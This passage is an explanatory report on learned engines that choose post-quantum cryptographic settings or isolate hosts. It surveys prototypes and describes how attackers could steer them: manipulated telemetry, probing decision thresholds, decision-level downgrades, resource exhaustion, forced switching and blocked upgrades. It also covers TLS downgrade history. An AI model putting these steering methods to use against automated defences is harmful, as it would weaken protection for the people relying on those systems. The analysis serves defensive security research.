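# Adversarial robustness of AI engines that change security configurations

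## What a learned security-configuration engine is and does

A security configuration is the set of choices that determine how a computer system protects itself, such as which algorithm encrypts a connection, how long a key stays in use, which traffic a firewall lets through, and which machines may exchange data. Administrators usually fix these choices in advance and change them by hand. Researchers have built prototypes in which a software component, called a decision engine, makes the choices while the system runs, based on measurements of traffic, hardware load and suspected attacks. The engine either recommends a setting to a person or applies it directly. Each option available to the engine is called a configuration action. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which the engine keeps choosing sound settings while someone tries to make it choose bad ones.

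Much of the recent interest in these engines comes from post-quantum cryptography (PQC), the family of algorithms meant to resist attackers who have quantum computers. These algorithms tend to have larger keys and signatures than the ones they replace, and some need more computation, which is a problem on a sensor or a car's control unit. This led to the idea of using strong protection only when conditions call for it, which requires crypto-agility, the ability to replace cryptographic algorithms without redesigning the system that uses them. An administrator can use crypto-agility without any machine learning, by editing a file once every few years, while a decision engine uses it continually, sometimes many times a minute, with no administrator present.

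### One session, from measurement to setting

*Distributed Quantum Learning over Near-term Devices* (Pokharel, Shaon and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest of the published designs. Eight Raspberry Pi computers, which stand in for the control boards of small quantum computers, train a shared machine-learning model with a central server. In every round, the selected devices send their updated model parameters to the server, and those messages need protection from eavesdroppers and forgers.

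This uses two kinds of public-key cryptography, key encapsulation and digital signatures. Key encapsulation gives both ends a shared secret. The sender uses the receiver's public key to produce a random secret and a ciphertext from which only the holder of the matching private key can recover it. Both ends then derive a symmetric key from the secret and use it to encrypt the data. For a digital signature, the sender computes the signature from the message with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the message came from that sender and was not changed on the way. Pokharel and colleagues use ML-KEM (formerly Kyber) for encapsulation and ML-DSA (formerly Dilithium) for signatures, both standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each comes in three strengths, and the stronger versions need more computation.

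The engine on the server decides which strength applies. At each round it goes through the following steps.

1. The server extracts 32 features from the network traffic, among them the duration of a flow, the number of bytes and packets, and the jitter. Measurements, logs and alerts of this kind, from which an engine infers the state of the system, are its telemetry.
2. A trained classifier, in this case a small quantum neural network on five qubits, assigns the traffic to a class: normal traffic or one of four types of attack.
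3. A fixed mapping turns the class into a threat level. Normal traffic gives level 0. Probing, which the training data label "Reconnaissance" or "Analysis", gives level 1. A direct attack ("Exploit" or "Generic") gives level 2.
4. The server looks up the level in a table and reads off the settings.
5. It sends the settings to the devices, which use them in the next round.

| Setting | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
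|---|---|---|---|
| Key encapsulation | ML-KEM-512 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Signature algorithm | ML-DSA-44 | ML-DSA-65 | ML-DSA-87 |
| Signing of updates | only at the start | every 5 rounds | every round |
| Re-keying (fresh keys) | only at the start | every 5 rounds | every round |
| Share of devices taking part | 80% | 80% | 50% |

At level 2 the server also excludes the device it has identified as the source of the attack. The server sets the final level from the classifier's confidence over several recent rounds, so that one odd measurement doesn't trigger an escalation. (The paper gives the level 1 signing rate as 0.2 in its table and 0.5 in its text; 0.2 fits the stated interval of five rounds.)

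A device can use ML-KEM-512 and send its update unsigned during a quiet round. A round or so later, it can be generating new ML-KEM-1024 keys and signing everything because a classifier on another machine changed its output. Neither this change nor the return to the lighter settings requires anyone's approval.

In the test, a configuration that stayed at level 2 for all 50 rounds spent 1.95 times as long on security operations as the adaptive one. That ratio depends on the attack schedule Pokharel and colleagues chose, with simulated threats in rounds 20 to 30 and 40 to 50. Adapting would save much less time on a network under constant probing. The reported detection accuracy of over 91% measures performance on a familiar dataset more than on a live network, because only seven of the 32 features came from traffic generated during the experiment. The other 25 were copied from a matching sample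 in the training data.

### The control loop and the learning problem

Engineers of self-adapting systems call this sort of cycle a monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop. Monitoring collects telemetry, analysis uses it to assess the situation, planning selects a response, and execution carries it out. All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, such as cost tables and trained models. The system of Pokharel and colleagues uses learning only in the analysis step, where a trained model identifies the threat. The planning step then looks up the response in a table that a person wrote.

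An engine can also learn the planning step. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score after each, and gradually learns to choose the actions that score well over time. Its mathematical framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (descriptions of the situation at one moment), a set of actions, a rule for how one state follows another, and a reward (the score for each step). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so the state must contain everything relevant. The program learns a policy, which is a function from the observed state to an action. Security staff also use "policy" for an organisation's requirements, which this report calls "security rules" to avoid confusion.

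A compact example is *Adaptive Quantum-Classical Hybrid Authentication* (2025), a preprint without peer review, which proposes a framework named AHAF. Its state has six variables: a threat score between 0 and 1, the error rate on a quantum communication link, the amount of quantum-generated key material in stock, the protocol now in use, the network round-trip time, and the server's processor load. There are four actions: keep the present protocol, or switch to a classical, a post-quantum or a quantum one. The reward is

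$$R = w_{sec}\,\mathrm{Sec} - w_{perf}\,\mathrm{Perf} - w_{cost}\,\mathrm{Cost},$$

a security score for the active protocol minus penalties for delay and for the use of scarce resources. The weights in the prototype were 1.0, 0.3 and 0.78. They carry a good deal of the design, because they fix how much delay a unit of security is worth, and the learning algorithm will pursue exactly that exchange rate.

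How does a policy come out of this? One common method, Q-learning, estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for every pair of state and action: the total reward that should follow if the engine takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts well afterwards. After each step the algorithm moves its estimate towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

the reward just received plus the value of the best action in the new state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. During training the program picks some actions at random, so that it does not settle too early on the first tolerable one. Once the estimates are stable, the policy is to take the action with the highest value. The gap between that value and the second-highest is the decision margin, and where the margin is thin, a small change in the inputs can reverse the choice.

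Tabular Q-learning stores one number for each pair of state and action, which takes little compute but works only when there are few states. A deep Q-network replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and returns one value for each action. It also returns values for states that never occurred in training, but these may be inaccurate.

AHAF's results deserve little weight. The framework reached 99.9% uptime and suffered no breaches in a simulated man-in-the-middle attack, but the prototype modelled each protocol's delay and resource use instead of running the protocols, and several entries in the bibliography are class notes, blog posts or works credited to "Anonymous". The paper is still useful as a plain statement of the decision problem. When a flood of requests overloads the server, the framework is designed to avoid computationally heavy protocols and stay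 with light classical ones.

### A scoring formula with learned weights

*Adaptive Quantum-Safe Cryptography for 6G Vehicular Networks via Context-Aware Optimization* (Sengupta, Raikwar et al., 2026) describes CAAP (context-aware adaptive post-quantum cryptography), a partly learned system that protects messages between vehicles, and between vehicles and roadside units. Safety messages on these links have a latency budget of 5 to 20 milliseconds, and the post-quantum options differ widely in how much of it they use. A SPHINCS+ signature is 17 kilobytes, compared with 2.7 for Dilithium, while Classic McEliece has tiny ciphertexts but a 240-kilobyte public key.

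Every 20 to 50 milliseconds the vehicle refreshes a list of measurements: signal-to-noise ratio, packet error rate, speed, acceleration, the time for which the radio link should hold, processor load and the urgency of the message. Simple filters and regression models project these values 100 to 200 milliseconds ahead. The engine then gives each candidate $a$ a score,

$$L(a) = w_1 T_{lat} + w_2 C_{comp} + w_3 S_{comm} - w_4 \sigma_{sec},$$

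where the terms stand for latency, computation, communication overhead and cryptographic strength. The lowest total wins.

An evolutionary algorithm searches for the weights. It keeps a small population of candidates, each pairing one cryptographic scheme with one set of weights. It combines the weights of candidates that did well, adds small random changes (mutations), and repeats. With four schemes and fewer than 40 candidates, Sengupta and colleagues put the running time under one millisecond on a processor of the kind found in cars. Tabular Q-learning also adjusts the weights, along with the mutation rate. Its reward falls with latency and with every switch of algorithm, and rises with cryptographic strength and signal quality, though the choice of algorithm can hardly affect signal quality.

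The Q-learner therefore tunes the search that picks an encryption scheme, rather than picking one itself. Its main effect in the experiments was to cut switches from 14.2 to 4.3 a minute, and it also cut average latency from 7.8 to 7.2 milliseconds. After each decision, a signed exchange moves both vehicles to the new setting together. This safeguard belongs with the limits enforced outside the engine.

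The published design has problems that matter when reasoning about attacks on it. A complete configuration needs both a key-encapsulation scheme and a signature scheme. Sengupta and colleagues define their options as such pairs, but acknowledge that selection currently works on individual primitives. In the experiments, Kyber, which can only establish keys, competes with SPHINCS+, which can only sign, even though neither can replace the other.

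The reported latencies are also hard to reconcile with how often the engine chose each scheme. It chose SPHINCS+ in 69.1% of cases, Kyber in 26.9% and Dilithium in 4.0%. Used alone, the three have latencies of 17.4, 9.3 and 10.8 milliseconds. Weighting those latencies by the selection shares gives about 15 milliseconds (an illustrative figure, not one from the paper), roughly twice the 7.2 that the adaptive system achieved. For both to be right, the engine must have chosen SPHINCS+ only when it ran far faster than its average, which is possible. But SPHINCS+ has the highest baseline cost of the four schemes in the paper, at 1.89 against 1.09 for Kyber, so the engine's preference for it must come from shifts in context and weights that the published averages leave out. The tests used only recorded or modelled data: vehicle movements from a Luxembourg traffic scenario, historical weather, a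 standard radio-channel model and a simulated 800 MHz processor.

### A learned choice among twenty options

*Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Quantum-Safe Cryptography for DN25-Compliant Smart Environments* (Noetzold, Barbosa and colleagues, accepted by IEEE Access in 2026) describes the most ambitious of the cryptographic engines. DN25 is a communication protocol that the same group designed for buildings and industrial sites with many connected devices. In this engine, a neural network makes the selection itself, once for each transaction.

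Suppose a sensor has a reading to send to a gateway. The engine first checks that the request is well formed and extracts its features: a risk score, the payload size, the latency budget, the processor load, and the device's type, firmware and region. It adds the communication history between the two endpoints, such as recent delays and failure rates. An anomaly detector adds a score between 0 and 1. A separate component translates the applicable security rules into constraints, such as a minimum key size or a ban on certain algorithms. An encoder merges all of this into one state vector. The policy takes the vector and returns an algorithm, and the design also allows it to return parameters such as key size and key lifetime.

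The list of algorithms has twenty entries, including conventional ciphers and public-key schemes (AES, ChaCha20, RSA, elliptic curves), six post-quantum schemes and five forms of quantum key distribution. In quantum key distribution, two parties build a shared key from the states of single photons or faint light pulses, and an eavesdropper who measures the light disturbs it in a way the parties can detect. The method needs dedicated optical hardware and a separate authenticated channel. Three more entries are hybrids, which combine two methods with the intention that an attacker must break both. The last entry is a plain AES setting, used as the fallback when the engine's choice fails or is rejected.

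A component called the negotiator then checks the choice against the receiving device's capabilities and the security rules. If the check fails, the fallback procedure supplies a conservative alternative. The cryptographic module executes the original choice or the alternative, and a monitoring module records the outcome and converts it into a reward for further training. Several sites can pool what their models learn by averaging the models, which has security consequences of its own.

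Noetzold and colleagues trained a deep Q-network over 50,000 episodes of up to 100 decisions each and then examined more than 30,000 decisions. Post-quantum schemes made up 33.4% of the choices, classical ones 28.1%, quantum key distribution 23.9% and hybrids 14.6%. The abstract presents the 33.4% and the 23.9% as increases in high-risk scenarios, but in the results they are shares of all decisions. Operations succeeded in 78.0% to 82.5% of cases, depending on the family, so about one attempt in five ended in a timeout, an incompatibility or a rule violation. That is a high rate for a mechanism that runs before every transaction, and it makes what happens after a failure, including the fallback, a routine part of the system's behaviour.

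The tests ran on a server, a Raspberry Pi 4 and an ESP32-S3 microcontroller, which is more physical hardware than most such studies use, though the quantum links were emulated. The engine's speed on the small devices is unclear. The paper's table lists 120 milliseconds per decision on the Raspberry Pi and 350 on the microcontroller, but its text gives 0.84 and less than 4.2 milliseconds, so the table's figures are more than 80 times larger. The engine also chooses among algorithms that do different jobs, the same flaw as in CAAP's experiments. AES encrypts data, Kyber establishes keys and Dilithium signs, so choosing Dilithium alone leaves open what encrypts the payload.

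### Agents that isolate machines

The same mathematics can also decide which machines may stay connected, as reinforcement-learning agents do in autonomous network defence. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) describes this field from the viewpoint of Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. Training environments typically let the agent add firewall rules, block addresses, isolate hosts, set up decoy machines and restore a compromised host to its original state.

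CybORG, the Cyber Operations Research Gym, is a widely used environment that simulates a company network in which a defending program and an attacking program take turns. By default, the defender observes one row of data per machine, which shows whether the attacker scanned or exploited the machine in the previous turn and what level of control, if any, the attacker now has. For example, a row might show that host 2 was just exploited and that the attacker has administrator rights there. The policy maps all the rows to one action, such as restoring host 2. The reward reflects the organisation's priorities, so a company that gives availability a large weight will train an agent that is slower to take a busy server offline.

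This default view is unrealistic because the defender sees everything the attacker does. Oesch and colleagues added adjustable probabilities of detection. With the values they considered realistic, the defender notices a new user account half the time, a new process 15% of the time and a new session 5% of the time. These probabilities affected the agent's performance. They also replaced the raw view with simulated alerts from existing detection tools. With a perfect detector, agents trained on these alerts did better than those trained on the original view. An agent trained on alerts would fit more easily into a security team's existing tools, but its decisions would depend on those tools' output.

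These agents may need complete retraining when the network gains a new machine or they gain a new defensive action, because neural networks normally expect inputs and outputs of a fixed size. Training also takes thousands to millions of repetitions from a known starting point, which no working network can provide. The agents therefore train in a simulated or emulated network, and what they learn has to carry over to a real one.

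### Advice, action and fixed rules

The same trained model can be used in an engine that advises or one that acts. An advising engine shows its recommendation to an operator, who can compare it with other information and refuse it. An acting engine changes the setting itself, and an operator learns of the change afterwards, if at all. Noetzold and colleagues' engine can "recommend or enforce", but their specified loop goes from the policy through the negotiator to execution without a human step. The engine notifies an operator only after a failure or when the anomaly score is critical. Pokharel and colleagues' server also distributes its settings automatically.

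Acting without human approval of each choice is almost unavoidable for engines that set the cryptography of individual sessions. CAAP updates its information about its environment up to fifty times a second, too fast for a person to approve each choice. People can only set the limits in advance and audit the record. Isolating a host is slower and rarer, so human approval remains practical there, although it gives an intruder more time. Oesch and colleagues say it is still unsettled which automated actions the rules of a security operations centre would permit at all. The same question applies to agents built on language models, a separate family with a far wider range of possible actions.

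Engines also differ in how much of the decision they have learned. At one end stand systems that adapt without learning anything. Bishwas, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Secure-by-Construction (QSC)*, propose a scheme for protecting the links between cooperating AI agents. For each link it selects one of three levels of protection: post-quantum cryptography alone, the same with random numbers from a quantum source, or both of these together with quantum key distribution. The selection maximises

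$$\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Sec} - \lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{Lat} - \lambda_c\,\mathrm{Cost},$$

that is, security minus weighted latency and cost, and it admits only options that comply with the regulations of the regions at both ends.

The formula looks almost the same as AHAF's reward but is used differently. AHAF uses the weighted sum as a signal to train its policy, a neural network whose choices may not match the sum in a given state. In the scheme of Bishwas and colleagues, the sum is the decision rule, so the same inputs and weights always give the same answer, and an auditor can recompute it by hand. The rule has no training process to corrupt, though someone could still feed it false inputs.

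Most of the learned designs fall between these ends. Pokharel and colleagues combine a learned judgement about the threat with a readable response table. CAAP uses a readable scoring formula whose weights are adjusted by learning. In the engine of Noetzold and colleagues, the learned part makes the choice, and hand-written checks surround it. Judging whether the AI in such a system is robust therefore requires knowing which step was learned, what data it takes in, and what the steps around it will accept.

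### How much of this is in use

None of these works reports such an engine in charge of a production network. Pokharel and colleagues worked on a laboratory network with simulated threats. Sengupta and colleagues list the lack of validation in live deployment as a limitation. Noetzold and colleagues processed tens of thousands of requests on real devices, but under experimental conditions and with emulated quantum links. They leave integration with standard protocols such as TLS, which secures most web traffic, to future work.

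Oesch and colleagues wrote in 2024 that network-defence agents were "still not used in practice", which does not establish whether they are in use in late 2026. The same article describes CASTLE, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that required its contractors to show their agents working inside an actual network. The planned site was a section of an existing network. Oesch and colleagues caution that even if an agent succeeded there, retraining it for another organisation's network would not be trivial.

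The lack of published deployments is weak evidence that none exist, because a vendor could put a learned selector into a firewall or a vehicle without publishing a paper. It is more certain that, for engines not built on language models, the public evidence on robustness comes from prototypes and simulators, where the system's designers generally also wrote the attacks.

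## Why such an engine gives attackers a new target

When an administrator writes a fixed setting into a file, an outsider who wants a weaker one has to get at the file or at the administrator. A decision engine opens another route, because it picks the setting from measurements, and outsiders can influence some of those measurements. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. The engine's output changes how strong the protection is.
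2. Some of its inputs are quantities that an outsider can influence.
3. By varying those inputs and watching what happens, the outsider can learn roughly where the output changes.
4. Other machines obey the output, because the engine has legitimate authority over the setting.
5. The outsider can therefore obtain a weaker setting without breaking a cipher or forging a message.

### Steering the setting from outside

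The options in the published designs differ in strength. The lightest level in Pokharel and colleagues' system leaves nearly all model updates unsigned, and AHAF can replace a post-quantum protocol with a classical one that a future quantum computer could break. The idea of basing such choices on measurements is older than these prototypes. Hohm, Heinemann and Wiesmaier (2022), in *Towards a maturity model for crypto-agility assessment*, describe "context agility", in which a system automatically derives its algorithms and their strength from its own attributes.

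How much an outsider can influence the inputs varies by engine. Sengupta and colleagues trust a vehicle's own speed and environmental sensors, but they assume that an attacker can manipulate anything measured over the network, such as the signal-to-noise ratio and the packet error rate. The attacker may forge these values or jam the channel, in which case the vehicle correctly measures a channel that really is bad. The classifier of Pokharel and colleagues uses the length and size of traffic flows, which anyone who can send packets into the network can affect. AHAF uses processor load, which rises when someone sends enough requests.

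Some inputs are a device's own reports about itself. In *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices*, Bradley and Barrera (2022) analysed recorded traffic from 55 consumer devices and found seven that disclosed their firmware version in unencrypted traffic. They suggest that a firewall could read these versions and automatically quarantine a device once someone publishes a vulnerability in its firmware. They add that this assumes devices report accurately, and a malicious device may not. Such a device could stay connected by reporting a safe version number.

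To probe the engine, an outsider must see what it chose, which is often easy. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2018) specifies encryption for every handshake message after the server's first reply, but that reply lists the chosen algorithms unencrypted. Message sizes also reveal the choice, since a SPHINCS+ signature is several times as long as a Dilithium one. Suppose an engine switches to a lighter algorithm when packet loss passes some unknown value between 0 and 100%. An attacker who controls the loss rate can try 50%, see which algorithm appears, and halve the remaining range with each further try. Seven tries locate the switching point to within one percentage point.

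Real engines are harder to map than that because they combine many inputs, some of them noisy. The server that Pokharel and colleagues describe bases its threat level on several rounds of measurements. Its classifier also treats reconnaissance as a threat, so careless probing would raise the level of protection. The claim that attackers can map an engine by probing it is therefore the least certain step in the argument, and it rests more on reasoning about the designs than on experiments. But an attacker who owns a copy of the product can probe that copy instead, and one who can push an input far past any plausible threshold doesn't need to know the exact threshold.

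The engine's authority over security settings is the easiest part of the argument to establish. In Pokharel and colleagues' system, devices apply whatever settings the server sends. In Noetzold and colleagues' design, a negotiator checks each choice first, but a choice based on manipulated telemetry can still be compatible and permitted. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy because an attacker can get it to use authority that the attacker lacks.

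### Protocol downgrade

Attackers have pushed connections onto weak settings since the early versions of SSL, the predecessor of TLS, but by tampering with the negotiation between machines rather than by manipulating an AI engine. When two machines open a connection, one lists the algorithms it supports and the other picks from the list. In a protocol downgrade, an attacker on the path between them alters these messages so that the machines settle on something weaker than they would otherwise have chosen.

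*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a small protocol that negotiates a Diffie-Hellman group. In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, two machines send each other public values and compute a shared secret. The group is the set of numbers they calculate with, and if it is too small, an attacker can work out the secret from the public values. Machine A offers a strong group and a weak one. The attacker deletes the strong group from the list, so machine B chooses the weak one and signs its choice. The signature is valid, but it covers only the chosen group and not the list A sent, so neither machine notices the deletion. The attacker then computes the session keys.

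Their general definition compares the outcome with the outcome that should have occurred. Each side starts from a configuration, a statement of what it supports and prefers. The function Nego takes the initiator's configuration $\mathrm{cfg}_I$ and the responder's configuration $\mathrm{cfg}_R$ and returns the mode (the combination of protocol version, algorithms and identities) on which the two would agree with no attacker present. A completed session has suffered a downgrade if

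$$\mathrm{mode} \neq \mathrm{Nego}(\mathrm{cfg}_I, \mathrm{cfg}_R)$$

and two further conditions hold. The session must have a partner, meaning a session in the opposite role with the same unique identifier, which in TLS can be the pair of random numbers that the two sides exchange. The two configurations must also be a pair for which the protocol promises protection. The definition needs this restriction because no cryptography can help if both sides enable a mode that is entirely insecure. Strictly, the inequality covers any mode other than the prescribed one, though attackers normally want a weaker one.

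Two attacks from 2015 show how real protocols failed this test. Both relied on "export-grade" cryptography, which was deliberately weak and left over from old American export rules. According to Bhargavan and colleagues, about a quarter of web servers still supported it, although it had been deprecated in 2000. In FREAK, the attacker got the server to answer with a short export-grade RSA key. The client had never offered to use such keys, but an implementation error made it accept them.

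Logjam needed no such error. The attacker made the server use a weak Diffie-Hellman group while the client proceeded as if it had negotiated an ordinary exchange. The server's signature covered the group but not the name of the cipher suite, which identifies the full combination of algorithms, so the client could not detect that the server was answering a different request. TLS ends its handshake with check messages that should expose such tampering, but once the attacker had broken the weak group, it could compute the keys and forge those messages.

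*Downgrade Resilience in Key Exchange*, by Kohlweiss, Bhargavan and colleagues, places POODLE on the same timeline of TLS failures. POODLE exploited the way browsers handled failed connections. The attacker made connection attempts fail until the browser retried with SSL 3.0, an old version whose padding let the attacker recover pieces of the encrypted data.

TLS 1.3 authenticates the whole negotiation. The server signs a hash (a short digest) of the transcript, which contains every handshake message so far, including the client's full list of offers. If an attacker deletes an entry from the list, the client's and server's transcripts differ, so the client's signature check fails and it ends the connection. Bhargavan and colleagues found that a draft of the standard still let an attacker push the two sides back to TLS 1.2, or exploit the fact that the hash restarted after a retry. They designed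 two fixes with the standard's working group. They then proved that, with honest server keys, an attacker can downgrade a client only if two server sessions produce the same random number, or if the attacker finds two transcripts with the same hash or forges a signature.

One of those fixes in the final standard is a marker. When a TLS 1.3 server negotiates TLS 1.1 or below, it must write a fixed value into the last eight bytes of its random number, so that a client which offered 1.3 can tell something is wrong. Implementations can still omit the marker, as a Mozilla bug report describes one server doing in tests with TLS 1.0 and 1.1. Rescorla (2026) replaced the 2018 text in July with a revised standard of the same title.

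### Decision-level downgrade

The proof takes both configurations as given. Bhargavan and colleagues describe them as static and want protection to depend only on these inputs to the negotiation. A decision engine writes one of the inputs shortly before the connection opens, so an attacker who manipulates the engine can change that input before the negotiation starts.

A decision-level downgrade is a weaker setting that the engine itself chooses because someone manipulated its inputs or its training, while every protocol message stays authentic. An extension of the same notation makes the difference exact. Let $f$ be the engine on the initiator's side, $x$ the telemetry it would have received without interference, $\tilde{x}$ the telemetry it did receive, and $S$ a measure of strength. The attacker succeeds if

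$$S(\mathrm{Nego}(f(\tilde{x}), \mathrm{cfg}_R)) < S(\mathrm{Nego}(f(x), \mathrm{cfg}_R)).$$

If the attacker corrupted the training instead, a changed engine $\tilde{f}$ replaces $f$ on the left. For settings that involve no negotiation, such as isolating a host, the comparison is directly between the engine's two outputs. In every cryptographic case, the mode in use is the one that Nego prescribes for the configurations in force, so no downgrade has occurred by the 2016 definition.

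In a hypothetical attack on AHAF's rule for overloaded servers, an attacker floods a server with requests. Processor load rises, and the engine switches from a post-quantum protocol to a light classical one. When a client connects, the two sides negotiate the classical protocol, then sign and verify the transcript. The attack requires no repeated random numbers, hash collisions or forged signatures. The signature proves that both sides saw the same offers, but the transcript doesn't record why the server's list of protocols was short. The attacker stores the traffic until a quantum computer can decrypt it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

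POODLE exploited a simple version of this structure. The browser had a hand-written retry rule that lowered the maximum protocol version it offered after a failed connection attempt. An attacker on the network path had complete control over whether an attempt failed. In the final attempt, the browser did offer SSL 3.0 and the server did accept it, but the handshake didn't show why the browser had offered that version. RFC 7507 fixed this by having a retrying browser add a value that marks the attempt as a fallback. A server that supports a newer version then refuses the connection. This works because the server can check with certainty whether it supports a newer version. The cause of packet loss can't be determined with the same certainty, since heavy rain, a tunnel and a jammer can all produce the same reading.

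Signing the telemetry isn't enough to prevent manipulation. A signature stops an attacker from altering a measurement on its way to the engine, but if the attacker jams the channel, the measurement is accurate. A lightweight algorithm may even be the right choice for a jammed channel, so the engine can work as designed and still give the attacker what they wanted.

Sengupta and colleagues put more into the signed exchange than TLS does. A vehicle proposing a new configuration sends a version number, a hash of the current context and a new random value. The other vehicle rejects any version number lower than the current one. The researchers present this as making a forced downgrade impossible. It does stop an attacker from replaying an old message, but it would block a weaker algorithm only if a higher number always meant a stronger one. The published switching rate suggests otherwise. If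 the numbers ranked the four schemes by strength, a vehicle could move up at most three times, yet even the steadier version of the system switched several times a minute. The version number appears to go up with each change, in which case a weaker scheme can arrive under a higher number with a valid signature.

### What an attacker could want

Weakening a setting is only one possible goal for an attacker. Sengupta and colleagues also list slower configurations and unstable transitions in their threat model, and the failure rules of their protocol suggest that an attacker could aim to keep an upgrade from ever taking effect.

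An attacker may prefer to make the defender choose the most resource-intensive setting. In Pokharel and colleagues' system, traffic that merely resembles an exploit could hold the server at its highest and most resource-intensive level. In a vehicle, the result would be delay, since SPHINCS+ used alone takes up most of even the most generous latency budget. Exhausting resources can also lead to a weaker setting. An engine such as AHAF, which tracks its stock of quantum-generated keys, might use up that stock on a false alarm and have only the alternatives left when a real attack begins.

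Constant switching does harm even when every individual setting is sound. An attacker can cause it by moving an input back and forth across a boundary, and each crossing requires new keys and another signed exchange. Sengupta and colleagues call these transitions an attack surface in their own right. Their engine's penalty for switching defends against this attack, but it could also make the engine slower to leave a bad setting, which may help an attacker who wants to keep it there.

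An attacker can block an upgrade just by making the change fail. If any check fails in the transition protocol of Sengupta and colleagues, both vehicles keep the version they already have. The paper calls this a safe rollback, and it is safe in the sense that the vehicles still understand each other. But an attacker who drops the right messages can use it to keep a weak old setting in place. The context hash may give the attacker another way to block the upgrade. Both vehicles must compute the same hash, so a one-digit difference in a reading is enough to reject the change. The context includes each vehicle's own speed and processor load, which normally differ, so the check can work only on values that both vehicles share or round in the same way. An attacker who disturbs the channel more for one vehicle than for the other could make those values disagree.

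### Automated defences turned on their owners

Attackers exploited automatic responses long before anyone trained a neural network to choose ciphers. For example, a login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords slows down guessing, but it also lets anyone who knows a username lock its owner out.

An intrusion-prevention system watches network traffic and automatically blocks addresses that appear to launch attacks. Because the ordinary Internet Protocol doesn't authenticate the sender's address, an attacker can send suspicious packets that carry the address of a legitimate host, such as a business partner's server. If the system takes that address as the true source, it blocks the partner. This works best when a single packet can trigger the block, because in a longer exchange the attacker would need to receive replies that go to the address's real owner. The attacker forges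 the sender's address but no authenticated message, and the blocking command is genuine.

In *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, Chung and Mok (2006) studied systems more like today's engines. A signature is a pattern of bytes that identifies a piece of malicious traffic. Worms spread faster than people could write signatures, so researchers built systems that extracted them automatically from suspicious traffic and passed them to a filter at the edge of the network. In an allergy attack, the attacker feeds the generator suspicious traffic that also contains material found in ordinary requests. The generator then produces a signature that matches those requests, and the defender's own filter begins to drop them.

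An obvious precaution is to test each new pattern against a collection of known normal traffic and discard any that match. This check might fail because the collection is a sample of past traffic, and a rare or new request may not appear in it. In a further paper, Chung and Mok argued that the check does not solve the problem when normal traffic has certain characteristics that are common in practice, and they devised two advanced attacks that it can't stop.

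This precedent supports the argument about authority and outside influence better than it supports the claim about weaker cryptography. Chung and Mok's attacker causes a denial of service, which resembles the resource-intensive setting or the wrongly isolated host, but cannot read anyone's messages.

### Objections to the argument

This weakness is largely not specific to learned engines, because people and fixed rules can also be deceived. The firewall that Bradley and Barrera imagine would follow a simple rule, and the scheme of Bishwas and colleagues involves no learning, yet a device that sends false information could mislead either one. The opening for attackers comes from making decisions automatically, based on inputs that outsiders can influence. Learning makes it worse because the decision boundaries may lie where no designer put them, and because the attacker can interfere with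 the training as well as with the inputs.

An engine differs from a human administrator mostly in pace. An administrator who changes a setting once every few years gives an attacker few chances, and can ask a colleague or wait a day before deciding. Even the steadier version of CAAP switched 4.3 times a minute, which would come to about 6,200 changes a day if it ran without a break, more than anyone could review. Bhargavan and colleagues quote the specification of IKEv2, a protocol that sets up encrypted links between networks, which advises a machine to log when it drops back to version 1. A log entry helps only if someone reads it, and the attacker's changes would be hard to find among thousands of routine ones. An engine can, however, compare dozens of measurements that a tired operator would ignore. Whether that makes it harder to deceive depends on how many of those measurements the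 attacker can alter at once.

A more serious objection is that no choice can do harm if the organisation has approved every setting on the list. The formal theory partly supports this. Bhargavan and colleagues describe a generalised version of Nego that returns a set of equally acceptable modes and tolerates attacks that influence which of them the two sides use. Under that version, even their small example protocol is secure against downgrades, provided that the machines' signing keys are honest. The attacker can still delete entries from the list but gains nothing by it, because every remaining common option is acceptable.

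An attacker who steers an engine from one approved option to another gains little if the two are equally acceptable. For example, there is no known practical attack on ML-KEM-512, so moving a connection there from ML-KEM-1024 gains the attacker little for now. The attacker gains more from a switch from signed to unsigned updates, or from post-quantum to classical protection for data that must stay secret for decades. Approved lists often contain such unequal options for practical reasons. Hohm and colleagues require all parts of a system to share at least one algorithm, note that excluding algorithms reduces interoperability, and accept that weak encryption is better than none when nothing stronger will work. Many engines, including CAAP, also score their options partly by strength, which would make little sense if the designers considered them equal.

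The objection therefore holds only for the goal of gaining access, and only if the weakest permitted setting is strong enough for the most sensitive data it will ever protect. In that case, an attacker cannot gain access by steering the engine's choice. This is the reason for a security floor, a minimum that the engine cannot go below. An attacker can still pursue the other goals, because resource-heavy settings, constant switching and blocked upgrades can all occur among options that are individually secure.

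A lack of documented attacks on working systems would not show that these engines are safe. Published research on cryptographic engines can't settle the question, since none of the prototypes ran a production network. Few deployments would mean few attacks whether or not the designs were vulnerable. Successful attacks would also be hard to recognise. The operator of a downgraded engine would find valid signatures, an approved algorithm and a log entry with poor channel conditions recorded as the reason for the change. To uncover the attack, someone would need an independent measurement of the channel or some other reason to doubt the recorded conditions.

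Chung and Mok faced a version of this objection in 2006. They wrote that machine learning researchers already knew about manipulated training. But Chung and Mok had seen no demonstration of its practical impact on real intrusion-detection systems, so they set out to provide one. Their demonstration did not show that criminals were using the method. The lack of recorded attacks is a reason to rank the present danger well below that of stolen passwords or unpatched software, but an engine should still be tested before deployment against someone who is trying to steer it.

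## Attacks on what the engine observes

Before testing an engine against an attacker, testers have to state what the attacker can change. In an observation attack, the attacker changes only the readings that a fully trained engine receives when it makes a decision, and leaves the engine's code intact.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) put this problem into mathematical form in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. The world is in a true state $s$. The attacker replaces it with an altered state $\hat{s}$, taken from a set $B(s)$ of allowed alterations. The engine's policy $\pi$ acts on the altered state, but the world moves on from the true one:

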